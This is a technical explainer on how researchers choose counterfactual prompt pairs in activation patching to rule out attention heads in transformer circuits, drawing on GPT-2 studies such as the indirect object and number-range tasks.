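# Choosing counterfactual datasets to rule out attention heads in circuit analysis

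## Attention heads, circuits and activation patching

Researchers use circuit analysis to find which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour and how those parts work together. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe a network's computation as an algorithm a person can follow. In language models, the parts studied are often attention heads, which move information from one word of a text to another. Researchers usually test a head by replacing its activation (the numbers it computes on one prompt) with its activation on a second prompt and checking whether the model's output changes. If the output barely changes, they rule the head out. The choice of second prompt matters a great deal, because a head whose activation is the same on both prompts cannot show an effect.

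The networks studied here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

### What a head reads and writes

Later circuit work took over its picture of this machinery from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model holds a vector, 768 numbers long in the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. The vector starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position. Each layer then adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, the attention step looks like this:

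x_new = x + h_1(x) + h_2(x) + … + h_12(x)

Here x is the stream before the step and each h is the output of one head. An MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each position separately, then adds its output to the stream in the same way. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

Textbook descriptions of attention stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as adding up a separate output from each head. The additive description makes experiments on single heads clean, because replacing a head's output means subtracting one vector from the sum and adding another. The other eleven heads in the layer don't change, and only later layers, which take the altered sum as their input, can be affected.

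To write to a position, an attention head computes a query from the residual stream at that position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. A softmax over the matches between the query and each key gives weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. A different prompt can change a head's output by changing either the attention pattern or the values.

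### Circuits and the indirect object task

A much-studied example is the indirect object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used to analyse GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The rule is to discard the name that occurs twice and give the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these prompts, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The task suits circuit analysis because the model performs it reliably and its answers are easy to score.

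Circuit analysis treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers claim is responsible for the behaviour. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of them, including 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head). These three carry out the last step of the rule. At the final "to", they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction.

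The other 118 heads are excluded, and these exclusions are most of the content of the circuit hypothesis. The whole model is trivially a circuit that performs the task perfectly, but it explains nothing. Researchers learn something only by finding out how much they can remove. The 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43 subsets, too many to try, so researchers mostly test heads one at a time and keep those with a visible effect. They later ablate everything outside the circuit at once and measure faithfulness, which is how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place throughout, so their exclusions concern only heads.

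Whether a circuit must be minimal is not settled. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey that ranks circuit discovery as the field's leading task, defines circuits as minimal subgraphs. But according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers usually show only that the components they kept are sufficient, without claiming that they are the smallest such set. Under this looser definition, a circuit may include heads that the behaviour doesn't need, but any head outside it must still be unnecessary for the behaviour.

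### Patching one activation at a time

Activation patching is the standard test of a single component, and it needs two prompts. The clean prompt is the one used to study the behaviour, here the sentence about Mary and John. The counterfactual prompt is a variation on it. For instance, changing one name gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John".

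1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of every head at every position.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the head under test, say 9.6 at the final "to", throw away its output and put the stored one in its place. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
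4. Compare the logits with those from step 2.
5. Go back to step 3 with the next head.

Patching every whole head, one at a time, takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. The sentence has 14 tokens, so patching every head separately at every position takes 2,016 runs. Researchers repeat the sweep on many pairs and average the results. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with a coarser sweep, which patches the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time, and then moving to single heads. Path patching, a finer variant, lets the changed activation reach only chosen later components.

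In the literature, interchange intervention, resample ablation, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis can each mean activation patching or a close relative of it.

The steps above describe noising, in which the researcher inserts counterfactual activations into the clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to keep the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and inserts activations from the clean run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

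Noising and denoising can give different results for the same head, as a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", head 0.0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompt is two random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, but denoising the head restores nothing, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace". A researcher who ran only the denoising sweep would therefore rule out a head that the model needs for the completion.

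### Measuring the change

The logit difference is the usual measure of how much the output changed on the indirect object task. It is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. Heads add vectors to a sum, and the logit difference is almost linear in that sum, so a head that contributes one unit scores about one unit regardless of what the rest of the model does. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by a component that raises both names' logits equally, which is useful for studying how the model distinguishes the names.

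Raw differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers often rescale them by the gap between the two unpatched runs. With noising, the normalised effect is

effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − counterfactual)

where each term is a logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John". Take some invented numbers. The clean run gives 3.6 and the counterfactual run gives −3.4, a gap of 7.0. Noising one head brings the clean run down to 1.5, so its effect is 2.1 / 7.0 = 0.30. Noising a second head gives 3.53, an effect of 0.01, and this is the sort of head that gets crossed off. A third head gives 4.3, an effect of −0.10: the model does better without its normal output. Such heads exist. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that 10.7 and 11.10 push against the right name.

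For denoising, the researcher measures how far the patched run rises from −3.4 towards 3.6. If patching the first head raises it only to −2.7, the head's effect is 0.7 / 7.0 = 0.10, a third of its effect under noising. The normalised effect depends on the pair of prompts as well as the head. If a different counterfactual prompt left the model undecided between the names, at 0, the same drop of 2.1 from noising would give an effect of 2.1 / 3.6, or 0.58. A cut-off such as 0.02 therefore has no fixed meaning unless the prompt pair is known.

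The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when the right name gains and when the wrong one loses. In a denoising experiment, a patch that only damages the model, making it less confident in its wrong answer, can therefore look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two names separately. The logit difference also doesn't measure changes to other words. If a patch halves the probability of both names, from 50% to 25% for "Mary" and from 2% to 1% for "John", the logit difference stays the same even though the model has become much less likely to produce either name.

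KL divergence catches this. It compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the patch. For each token one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its old and new probability, weights it by the old probability, and adds up the results:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(token) · log( P(token) / Q(token) )

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example just given, if the probabilities of all other words grow in proportion, it is about 0.15. It also counts any change from the original output, whether the patch helped or hurt the right answer, so heads that push against the answer cannot cancel those that push for it. However, it also picks up plenty of variation unrelated to the task. A head with no effect on the logit difference but a clear effect on KL divergence influences the output on these prompts, but not the behavior being tested.

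### Where the method comes from

The reasoning behind patching goes back to *Causation* (Lewis, 1973), which builds on a remark of Hume's to analyse a cause as something that makes a difference. One event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. To judge such a claim, Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which the cause is missing. Patching applies this test fairly literally by running the same model on the same prompt with one activation changed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, complains that interpretability research has taken the counterfactual theory for granted, along with its difficulties. According to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of debate have cast doubt on the simple form of the theory, and philosophers now mostly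 favour causal modelling with structural equations.

The formula comes from that framework. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself act on the disease. To measure how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin, Pearl withholds the drug and gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they were on the drug. The resulting change is the natural indirect effect. Noising does the same with a prompt in place of the drug and a head in place of the aspirin. The prompt stays clean while the head takes the value it would have had on the counterfactual.

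This quantity is hard to measure in patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but we can run a language model under both conditions. Pearl also shows that reversing the change in a linear system only flips the sign of the effect, so noising and denoising would give effects of the same size. A transformer is not linear, so a head like the invented one above, with 0.30 one way and 0.10 the other, could easily occur.

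In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in a study of gender bias. They measured the ratio between the probabilities of an anti-stereotypical and a stereotypical continuation, and defined an effect as the proportional change in that ratio. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 93. For heads, they used longer sentences in which "she" became "he", and they replaced attention patterns rather than outputs, so they tested where a head draws information from but not what it carries. Intervening on ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The effects of individual heads also added up to within about 11% of the joint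 effect, which supports testing heads one at a time, at least on that task.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation for a different purpose. They started with a candidate algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, stored the algorithm's one intermediate variable in a particular vector. They swapped that vector between pairs of inputs, about 7 million times, and checked whether BERT's answer changed when the algorithm's would. It did so consistently on several subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of 2,678 examples.

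A year later Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the approach of Vig and colleagues to grammar. Their counterfactual prompts changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural or back ("author", "authors"), and they measured the preference for the matching verb form. Intervening on single neurons gave clear results, but intervening on attention heads gave no consistent results that they could interpret. They reported this as a limit of what the intervention had found and did not conclude that heads play no part in agreement. The method is still used for such questions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching instead of newer causal methods because it needs no training and so cannot overfit.

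## How a matched pair of prompts rules out a head

A matched pair consists of a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt that differ in only one property, such as which name occurs twice or which number the sentence contains. If a head passes that property on to the output, replacing its activation in the clean run with its activation from the counterfactual run should change the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, researchers conclude that the head doesn't pass the property on. That conclusion applies only to the property that differs between the prompts, and the prediction can also stay the same for other reasons.

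### The effect of a head

The quantity behind the argument appears in general form in the work of Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. For a single head h it reads:

effect(h) = E[ d( M(x), M(x; h ← h(x′)) ) ]

Here x is the clean prompt and x′ is the counterfactual prompt. M(x) is the model's normal output on x, and M(x; h ← h(x′)) is its output on x when the researcher overwrites head h with the activation it has on x′. The function d measures how dissimilar the two outputs are and is zero when they are the same. It can be KL divergence or the absolute change in logit difference. E is the average over the pairs in a dataset.

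Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define this for any set of components a researcher believes are unimportant. If the belief is strictly correct, the effect should be exactly zero on every pair. They found that standard useless in practice because meeting it requires severely shrinking the dataset or declaring nearly every component important. They accept a small average effect instead.

Whether a head is ruled out can depend on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of faster patching methods, uses almost the same definition but averages the signed changes before taking the absolute value. Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The head scores 1 if the absolute value is taken for each pair before averaging, but it scores 0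 and gets ruled out if the signed changes are averaged first.

Sometimes this cancellation is what the researcher wants. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine prompts that name two animals and ask which is bigger. A component that favours common words would affect the answers, although it stores nothing about animals. If the dataset also contains every question with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the preference for common words helps on one version and hurts on the other, so its effect averages out. But averaging can also hide a head that matters to the task if it has opposite effects on different prompts, so they recommend measures such as average KL divergence, in which effects on different prompts cannot cancel.

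### What the pair holds constant

If a head has the same activation on both prompts, so that h(x′) = h(x), overwriting it replaces a vector with itself. The output does not change, so the effect is exactly zero. This holds for any network and any choice of d, however much the model depends on the head.

If a head responds only to features that the two prompts share, its activation is the same on both, so patching between them cannot detect it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that respond to which person is named. It misses components that register that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, although the model presumably needs both pieces of information to answer "Germany".

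Different pairs miss different components. With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt, the counterfactual "The Louvre is in" picks out components that handle the landmark. The counterfactual "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out components that handle the language and misses those that handle the landmark. To find what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the landmark fixed and patching between a prompt whose answer is its city and one whose answer is its country.

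Some zero effects are predictable without running the model. A head reads only from its own position and earlier ones, so all activations before the first changed token are identical on both prompts. In the previous section's sentence about Mary and John, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the 10th of 14 tokens. Of the 2,016 patches in a full sweep over heads and positions, 1,296 (144 heads at nine positions) must therefore give zero, whatever those heads do.

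A pair usually holds token positions constant too. In a two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also studied, heads receive position information separately from the tokens. Swapping tokens doesn't change that information, so the researchers could treat it as unimportant, even though one of the heads they studied works mainly by attending to the previous position.

Most heads' activations have both a constant part, which is the average over the dataset, and a variable part, which is whatever remains on a particular prompt. Patching within that dataset leaves the average unchanged, so it tests only the variable part. A head that pushes the model strongly towards names, but equally strongly on every prompt, will appear to do nothing.

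### Other causes of a zero effect

A non-zero effect requires the activation to differ between the prompts, so it is evidence that the head responds to something the researcher changed. The reverse doesn't follow. A head can respond to the change and still show no effect, which is easiest to see from an approximation that Kramár and colleagues use. For one pair, the signed change in the metric is roughly

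change ≈ (h(x′) − h(x)) · g

where g is the gradient, meaning how fast the metric rises as each number in the head's activation rises, measured on the clean prompt. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the activation is the same on both prompts, the first factor is zero. But the product is also zero if g is zero, or if the activation changes only in entries to which the output is insensitive. With two entries, a change of (3, 0) and a gradient of (0, 2) multiply to nothing, although the activation moved a good deal.

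In that last case the head's output encodes the property, but later layers don't read it from there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space. A change v belongs to it if adding v to any state in a given set doesn't change the result of the later computation. The null-space depends on which set is used, because a change that has no effect on one set of inputs may have one on a larger set.

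For example, later layers might read one part of an activation only by its sign. Changing that value from 3 to 5 would have no effect, but changing it from 3 to −3 could flip the answer. If all of a researcher's pairs kept the value positive, the researcher would rule out a head that decides the answer on other prompts.

Subtracting a head's activation on one prompt from its activation on the other helps distinguish a head that didn't respond to the change from one that responded without affecting the output. The researcher already has both activations from running the model on the two prompts. If the activation changed a lot and the output didn't, the pair was a meaningful test of the head, but if the activation hardly changed, the pair tested very little about it.

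Other causes are harder to spot. Later heads may compensate for the patched one, or several heads that carry the same information may already saturate the output. A head's direct contribution to the logits can also cancel its indirect contribution through later layers.

The approximation also saves computation. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each position separately. The gradient method estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. Kramár and colleagues found that it gives small estimates for some components with large true effects. For example, if a head's attention is already close to 100% on one token of the clean prompt, the gradient there is nearly zero, even though fully swapping the query or key could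 redirect the attention entirely. They therefore use the estimate to decide what to patch first, then patch random subsets of the rest to bound how much they may have missed. Dropping a head because its gradient estimate is small skips the test described by the effect formula.

### Choosing the pair

The first requirement is to change one property at a time. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one set of counterfactuals that alters the value of a fact and another that alters the definition of a rule. Using separate sets can distinguish the heads that read facts from those that read rules. If a counterfactual altered both at once, an effect at a head could come from either change.

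It is hard to change only one thing in ordinary text. An edit to one word also alters word frequencies and grammatical links, and the model may be reacting to those. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and looked at model outputs rather than activations. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. In their control, paraphrasing one sentence of the question changed the answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender in particular.

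Their remedy is to compare each edit with meaning-preserving edits that change a similar share of the tokens. When they applied it to an earlier study of bias in medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same comparison would make sense for heads. If patching from a paraphrase produces as large an effect as patching from the counterfactual, the effect is weak evidence that the head uses the intended property.

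Such side effects are a bigger problem for the heads a researcher keeps than for those they exclude. If a pair changes both gender and word frequency, a head may show an effect that has nothing to do with gender. A head that shows no effect has been tested on both changes, so the researcher can still exclude it unless the two effects cancel out. When excluding heads, changing too little is a more serious mistake than changing too much.

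The two prompts also have to line up token by token, because patching copies an activation from one run into the same position in the other. If the new name in the Mary and John sentence took two tokens instead of one, every later token would shift by one place, and the researcher would insert the activation for "gave" where the activation for "a" belongs. The grammar has to match too, because replacing a noun with a verb could change what the surrounding heads attend to, regardless of the property being studied.

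The usual solution is to discard pairs whose tokens don't line up. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how a model learns from examples in its prompt, keeps the number of tokens in each example's input and output the same. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged inputs, patches only replaced and misspelled words, not deleted or inserted ones, and drops any pair whose token counts still differ. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead matches the fixed section headings in its prompts, then maps the positions between them proportionally. This keeps an activation in roughly the right part of the prompt, but it relies on a rigid template.

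Requiring matched prompts to align token by token limits the inputs for which a head can be ruled out. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 assigns higher probability to endings above 32 in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but it treats 1700 and the more common years of the 20th century as single tokens. Hanna and colleagues left those years out, so their conclusions about a head cover only years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens.

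Both prompts should also be natural text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends replacing the key words with related ones of equal token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In the paper's experiments, every counterfactual prompt could also have been a clean prompt from the same dataset. Adding random noise to the input instead can put the model in states that no text produces.

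Even with two natural prompts, the patched run is a hybrid in which one head behaves as it would on x′ while the rest of the model starts from x. Perhaps no real prompt produces that combination. Grant and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If the model's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can give a point as far as r√2 from the centre, 41% beyond the edge. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) starts from this problem. Researchers read patching results as evidence about how the model normally works, which assumes that the model could plausibly be in the patched state. The deviation is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but otherwise it may activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. In a noising experiment, such a pathway could conceivably preserve the right answer and make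 a necessary head look dispensable. Using similar prompts should reduce this risk but doesn't remove it.

Finally, the model's answer has to change. If the output is the same on both prompts, even patching every head at once may change nothing, and the researcher could wrongly rule out all of them. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) therefore uses pairs for which the expected output after patching always differs from the original output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, keeps only pairs in which the clean score is positive and exceeds the counterfactual score by more than 0.5. This also prevents division by a very small difference from inflating the normalised effect. Some useful counterfactuals don't meet this requirement. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes some that change the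 meaning of a prompt but may not change the correct answer.

The size of the change in the answer also matters. Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the starting year with "01". A head that normally passes on "32" then passes on "01", and every ending from 02 to 32 becomes acceptable. If they had used "33", only the ending 33 would have changed from right to wrong, and patching heads that carry the year might have had almost no effect. The drawback of "01" is that the relevant heads attend less to the year, so the patch changed their attention as well as the information they passed on. Patching only the queries and keys, which determine the attention, reduced performance by 15%.

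*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) meets several of these requirements with a task in which a model names the larger of two numbers. Suppose the clean prompt contains 80 and 50 and the counterfactual prompt contains 20 and 50. Only one number changes, the format stays the same, and the correct answer changes from 80 to 50. When clean activations are patched into the counterfactual run, the model answers 20. The patch therefore carries the information that the first number is larger, but not the number 80 itself, so the score compares 20 with 50. A researcher who checked only whether the answer returned to 80 could have missed the effect and ruled out the components that make the comparison.

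### Which heads of GPT-2 use a number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this reasoning to a small behaviour of GPT-2. They gave it the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N runs from 0 to 100. After the hyphen, the natural continuation is a second number that completes a range, such as "20-30". After inspecting the outputs, they thought GPT-2 combined a few rules of thumb, favouring numbers that are larger than N but not hugely larger, and favouring round numbers, especially if N is round.

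They wanted to know which of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small use N to shape the prediction. Each pair was the same sentence with two different values of N. They patched one head at a time with its activation from the prompt containing the other number, measured the KL divergence from the normal prediction, and averaged it over 100 pairs.

For comparison, they repeated the sweep, but instead of using another number, they added random noise to the input and gave each head its activation from the noisy version. More heads showed an effect this way, and they measured two of the extra ones, 5.6 and 6.1, more closely. Without any intervention, the next token is a number 88.1% of the time.

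| Heads replaced | Replacement from | KL divergence | KL divergence among number completions | Chance that the next token is a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | noisy input | 0.025 | 0.006 | 82.5% |
| 5.6 | another number | 0.011 | 0.008 | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | noisy input | 0.017 | 0.004 | 83.9% |
| 6.1 | another number | 0.003 | 0.002 | 88.3% |
| all 144 | noisy input | 2.328 | 0.883 | 26.9% |
| all 144 | another number | 3.108 | 3.393 | 88.1% |

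Noise in either head makes the model less likely to continue with a number, but a different number in the same head makes almost no difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the two heads help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can destroy this information, but a different number preserves it because 37 and 62 are both numbers.

If they are right, the experiment rules out that heads 5.6 and 6.1 make much use of the value of N in choosing the continuation. The heads may still indicate to the rest of the model that a number is present, which the experiment can't rule out because every prompt in the dataset contains one.

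This dataset could not have shown which heads jointly recognise numbers, however many pairs the researchers had run. In the last row of the table, all 144 heads take their activations from a prompt with another number, yet the chance of a numerical completion is still 88.1%. This is unavoidable because the final token is a hyphen in both prompts, and only attention heads can bring information about N to that position. Replacing all of them therefore produces the prediction GPT-2 makes for the other number, which on average is just as likely to be numerical.

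### How firm the exclusion is

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe patching from another number as having no effect on these heads. That is fair for the probability of a number, because shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points over 100 pairs are too small to interpret without error bars, which the table doesn't give. The claim is less clear for the prediction as a whole, particularly for head 5.6, whose KL divergence of 0.011 is small but almost four times that of head 6.1.

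The column for number completions measures how much the patch changes the relative probabilities of different numbers, given that the next token is a number. For head 5.6 this is 0.008. Weighted by the 88% chance of a number, it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total of 0.011. Under noise, the same calculation accounts for only about a fifth of a total of 0.025. So when head 5.6 takes its activation from a prompt with a different number, most of the small effect is on which number comes next, which looks like a trace of the value of N.

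Replacing every head's output with its output on a prompt with a different number gives a KL divergence of 3.108. Replacing head 5.6 alone gives only 0.35% of that, and replacing head 6.1 alone gives about 0.1%. A researcher looking for the main heads that carry N can reasonably leave both out, but this table doesn't show that head 5.6 carries nothing about N.

The average could also hide a narrower role. Suppose a head conveys only whether N is a multiple of ten, and replacing it causes a KL divergence of 0.055 whenever that changes. Eleven of the numbers from 0 to 100 are multiples of ten, so if two are drawn at random, the chance that exactly one is a multiple of ten is about one in five. Over all pairs, the head would average 0.011, just like head 5.6. The table contains no evidence that head 5.6 does this, but doesn't rule it out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that their measure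 tolerates large effects on a few inputs, and that the maximum effect may suit some purposes better than the average.

The evidence that the two heads recognise numbers is weaker. It comes from the runs with noise, which can put the model in unnatural states. A noisy embedding may correspond to no number, or be unlike anything GPT-2 processed in training. The heads might then disturb the prediction because their output is strange, even if they normally play no part in recognising numbers. Still, the drops are not trivial. Noise in all heads lowers the chance of a number by 61 points, while noise in head 5.6 alone lowers it by 5.6 points and noise in head 6.1 alone by 4.2 points. A cleaner test would use a matched pair, in which the second prompt keeps the sentence but replaces N with an ordinary word that can also precede a hyphen, and would check whether patching the two heads lowers the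 chance of a number.

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called their account of the two heads speculation, but said the table was consistent with it. They also said that without a ground truth nobody can determine whether the sparser picture from matched numbers or the fuller one from noise is closer to the true mechanism. In 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* still listed the lack of a ground truth as the first obstacle to telling good interventions from misleading ones, because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

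### The heads that remain

After ranking the heads by average KL divergence, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a circuit greedily. They gave the top-ranked head the true number while all the others received the counterfactual one, then added the second-ranked head, and so on. When only heads 9.1 and 8.8 receive the true number, GPT-2 small recovers 72.8% of what it loses when no head receives it. With eight heads, it recovers 98.0%. The other 136 heads can all receive the counterfactual number at once with little damage, which is much better evidence for excluding them than 136 separate small effects. But this is evidence only about the value of N, because the excluded heads still receive a number.

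Hanna and colleagues provide some outside support for this result. They studied a similar problem in the same model, using sentences about wars and years, and also found heads 9.1 and 8.8 among the seven in their main circuit. They used a different template, counterfactual and measure (the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones). The two studies are not fully independent, as both came out of Redwood Research, but their agreement across two tasks makes it less likely that these heads stand out because of a quirk of one prompt.

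Heads 5.6 and 6.1 do not appear in the main circuit of Hanna and colleagues. This rules them out a second time, but only as heads that use the value of the year. Hanna and colleagues also replace one year with another in their counterfactual, so a head that only recognised numbers would be missing from their circuit too.

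## Matched prompts compared with noise, zeros and averages

The number-range experiment ruled out heads 5.6 and 6.1 because it always replaced their activations with ones from another sentence containing a number. Researchers can instead set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts or its output on an unrelated prompt, add noise to the input, or search for the constant replacement that least harms the model's performance. Each method gives every head a score, but different methods often lead researchers to exclude different heads.

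### What each replacement removes

In symbols, a head's activation on a prompt x is the sum of its constant and variable parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average over a set of prompts the researcher chooses, called the reference distribution, and δ(x) is the remainder. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare two common replacements. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

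Resample ablation draws another prompt x′ at random and inserts μ + δ(x′). This again keeps the average but replaces the details of x with those of x′. A matched counterfactual also inserts μ + δ(x′), but here x′ shares almost everything with x, so most of δ(x) is kept and only the part that depends on the changed property is lost.

If a hypothetical head's output in one direction averages 5 and ranges from 4 to 6, zero ablation shifts it by at least 4, mean ablation by at most 1 and resampling by at most 2. If later layers depend on a value near 5, zero ablation disrupts them even when variation between 4 and 6 does not.

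With Gaussian noise, the researcher intervenes earlier in the model, adding random numbers to the embeddings of chosen tokens (the vectors that represent those tokens at the model's input) and then running the model on the result. Zhang and Nanda scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Noise that strong can hide even what kind of word the token is.

The last option is an optimised constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the one vector a* that can stand in for the component on every prompt with the least disturbance to the model's predictions:

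a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; h ← a), M(x) ) ]

L is a loss that compares the ablated model's output with its normal output. No formula gives a* directly, so gradient descent is used to find it, starting from the mean.

### How a replacement can mislead later layers

According to Li and Janson, replacing a head's activation can hurt the model in two ways. The first is deletion, which removes information about x that later layers needed, and only this kind of damage is evidence that the head carries such information. The second is spoofing, in which the replacement brings in information of its own. The model may then process x as if it were some other input, or the new information may contradict what the untouched heads supply, leaving later layers with a combination that never occurred in training.

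Every replacement risks some spoofing. Zero is arbitrary, and a head may never output anything close to it. A mean can also be a value that never occurs. For example, if a head outputs +1 when the first name is the answer and −1 when the second one is, its average of 0 matches no real sentence. A resampled activation is real but comes from a different sentence, so it might mark a repeated name at a position where the current sentence has a verb. Noise added to an embedding disturbs every layer above it.

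Researchers can check how far an intervention moves activations outside their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered activations in Google's Gemma 3 with the natural spread at the same positions over 3,000 trials. After steering, patching or noising, the activation vector was 0.91 to 1.10 times its clean length, while the ratio for natural pairs mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.11. The drift was about as large at a neighbouring control position, where the interventions had a very different effect on the output, so drift alone could not explain the result.

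### Why Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name sentences

Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on the indirect object task in 2022 and got noisy results. They suspected that later layers use a head's average output as a fixed offset, which zeroing removes. They switched to mean ablation, which required choosing the sentences to average over.

Averaging a head's output over the task's own sentences can hide what the head does, because those sentences all repeat a name. A head that signals "this name has occurred before" does so on every one of them, so μ includes the signal, and replacing the head's output with μ preserves it. The replacement removes only the information about which name is repeated, since the names vary. A researcher could then rule out a head that the model needs to detect the repetition.

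Wang and colleagues instead averaged over the ABC distribution, which uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice and no single answer is right, so the average no longer contains the repetition signal. The average still contains whatever all ABC sentences share, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name.

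They also took a separate average for each template. The tenth token might be a name in one template and a conjunction in another, so an average over both would obscure the grammatical role of that position as well as the names. Averaging within a template preserves that role. However, the replacement still reflects the template of x, so this test would not detect a head that only helps the model parse the sentence.

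### Noise against a swapped name

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the same 500 indirect object prompts in two ways, with noise and with a token swap. Both methods targeted the second "John", which the swap replaced with "Mary". They then restored one head's clean output at a time (denoising) and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

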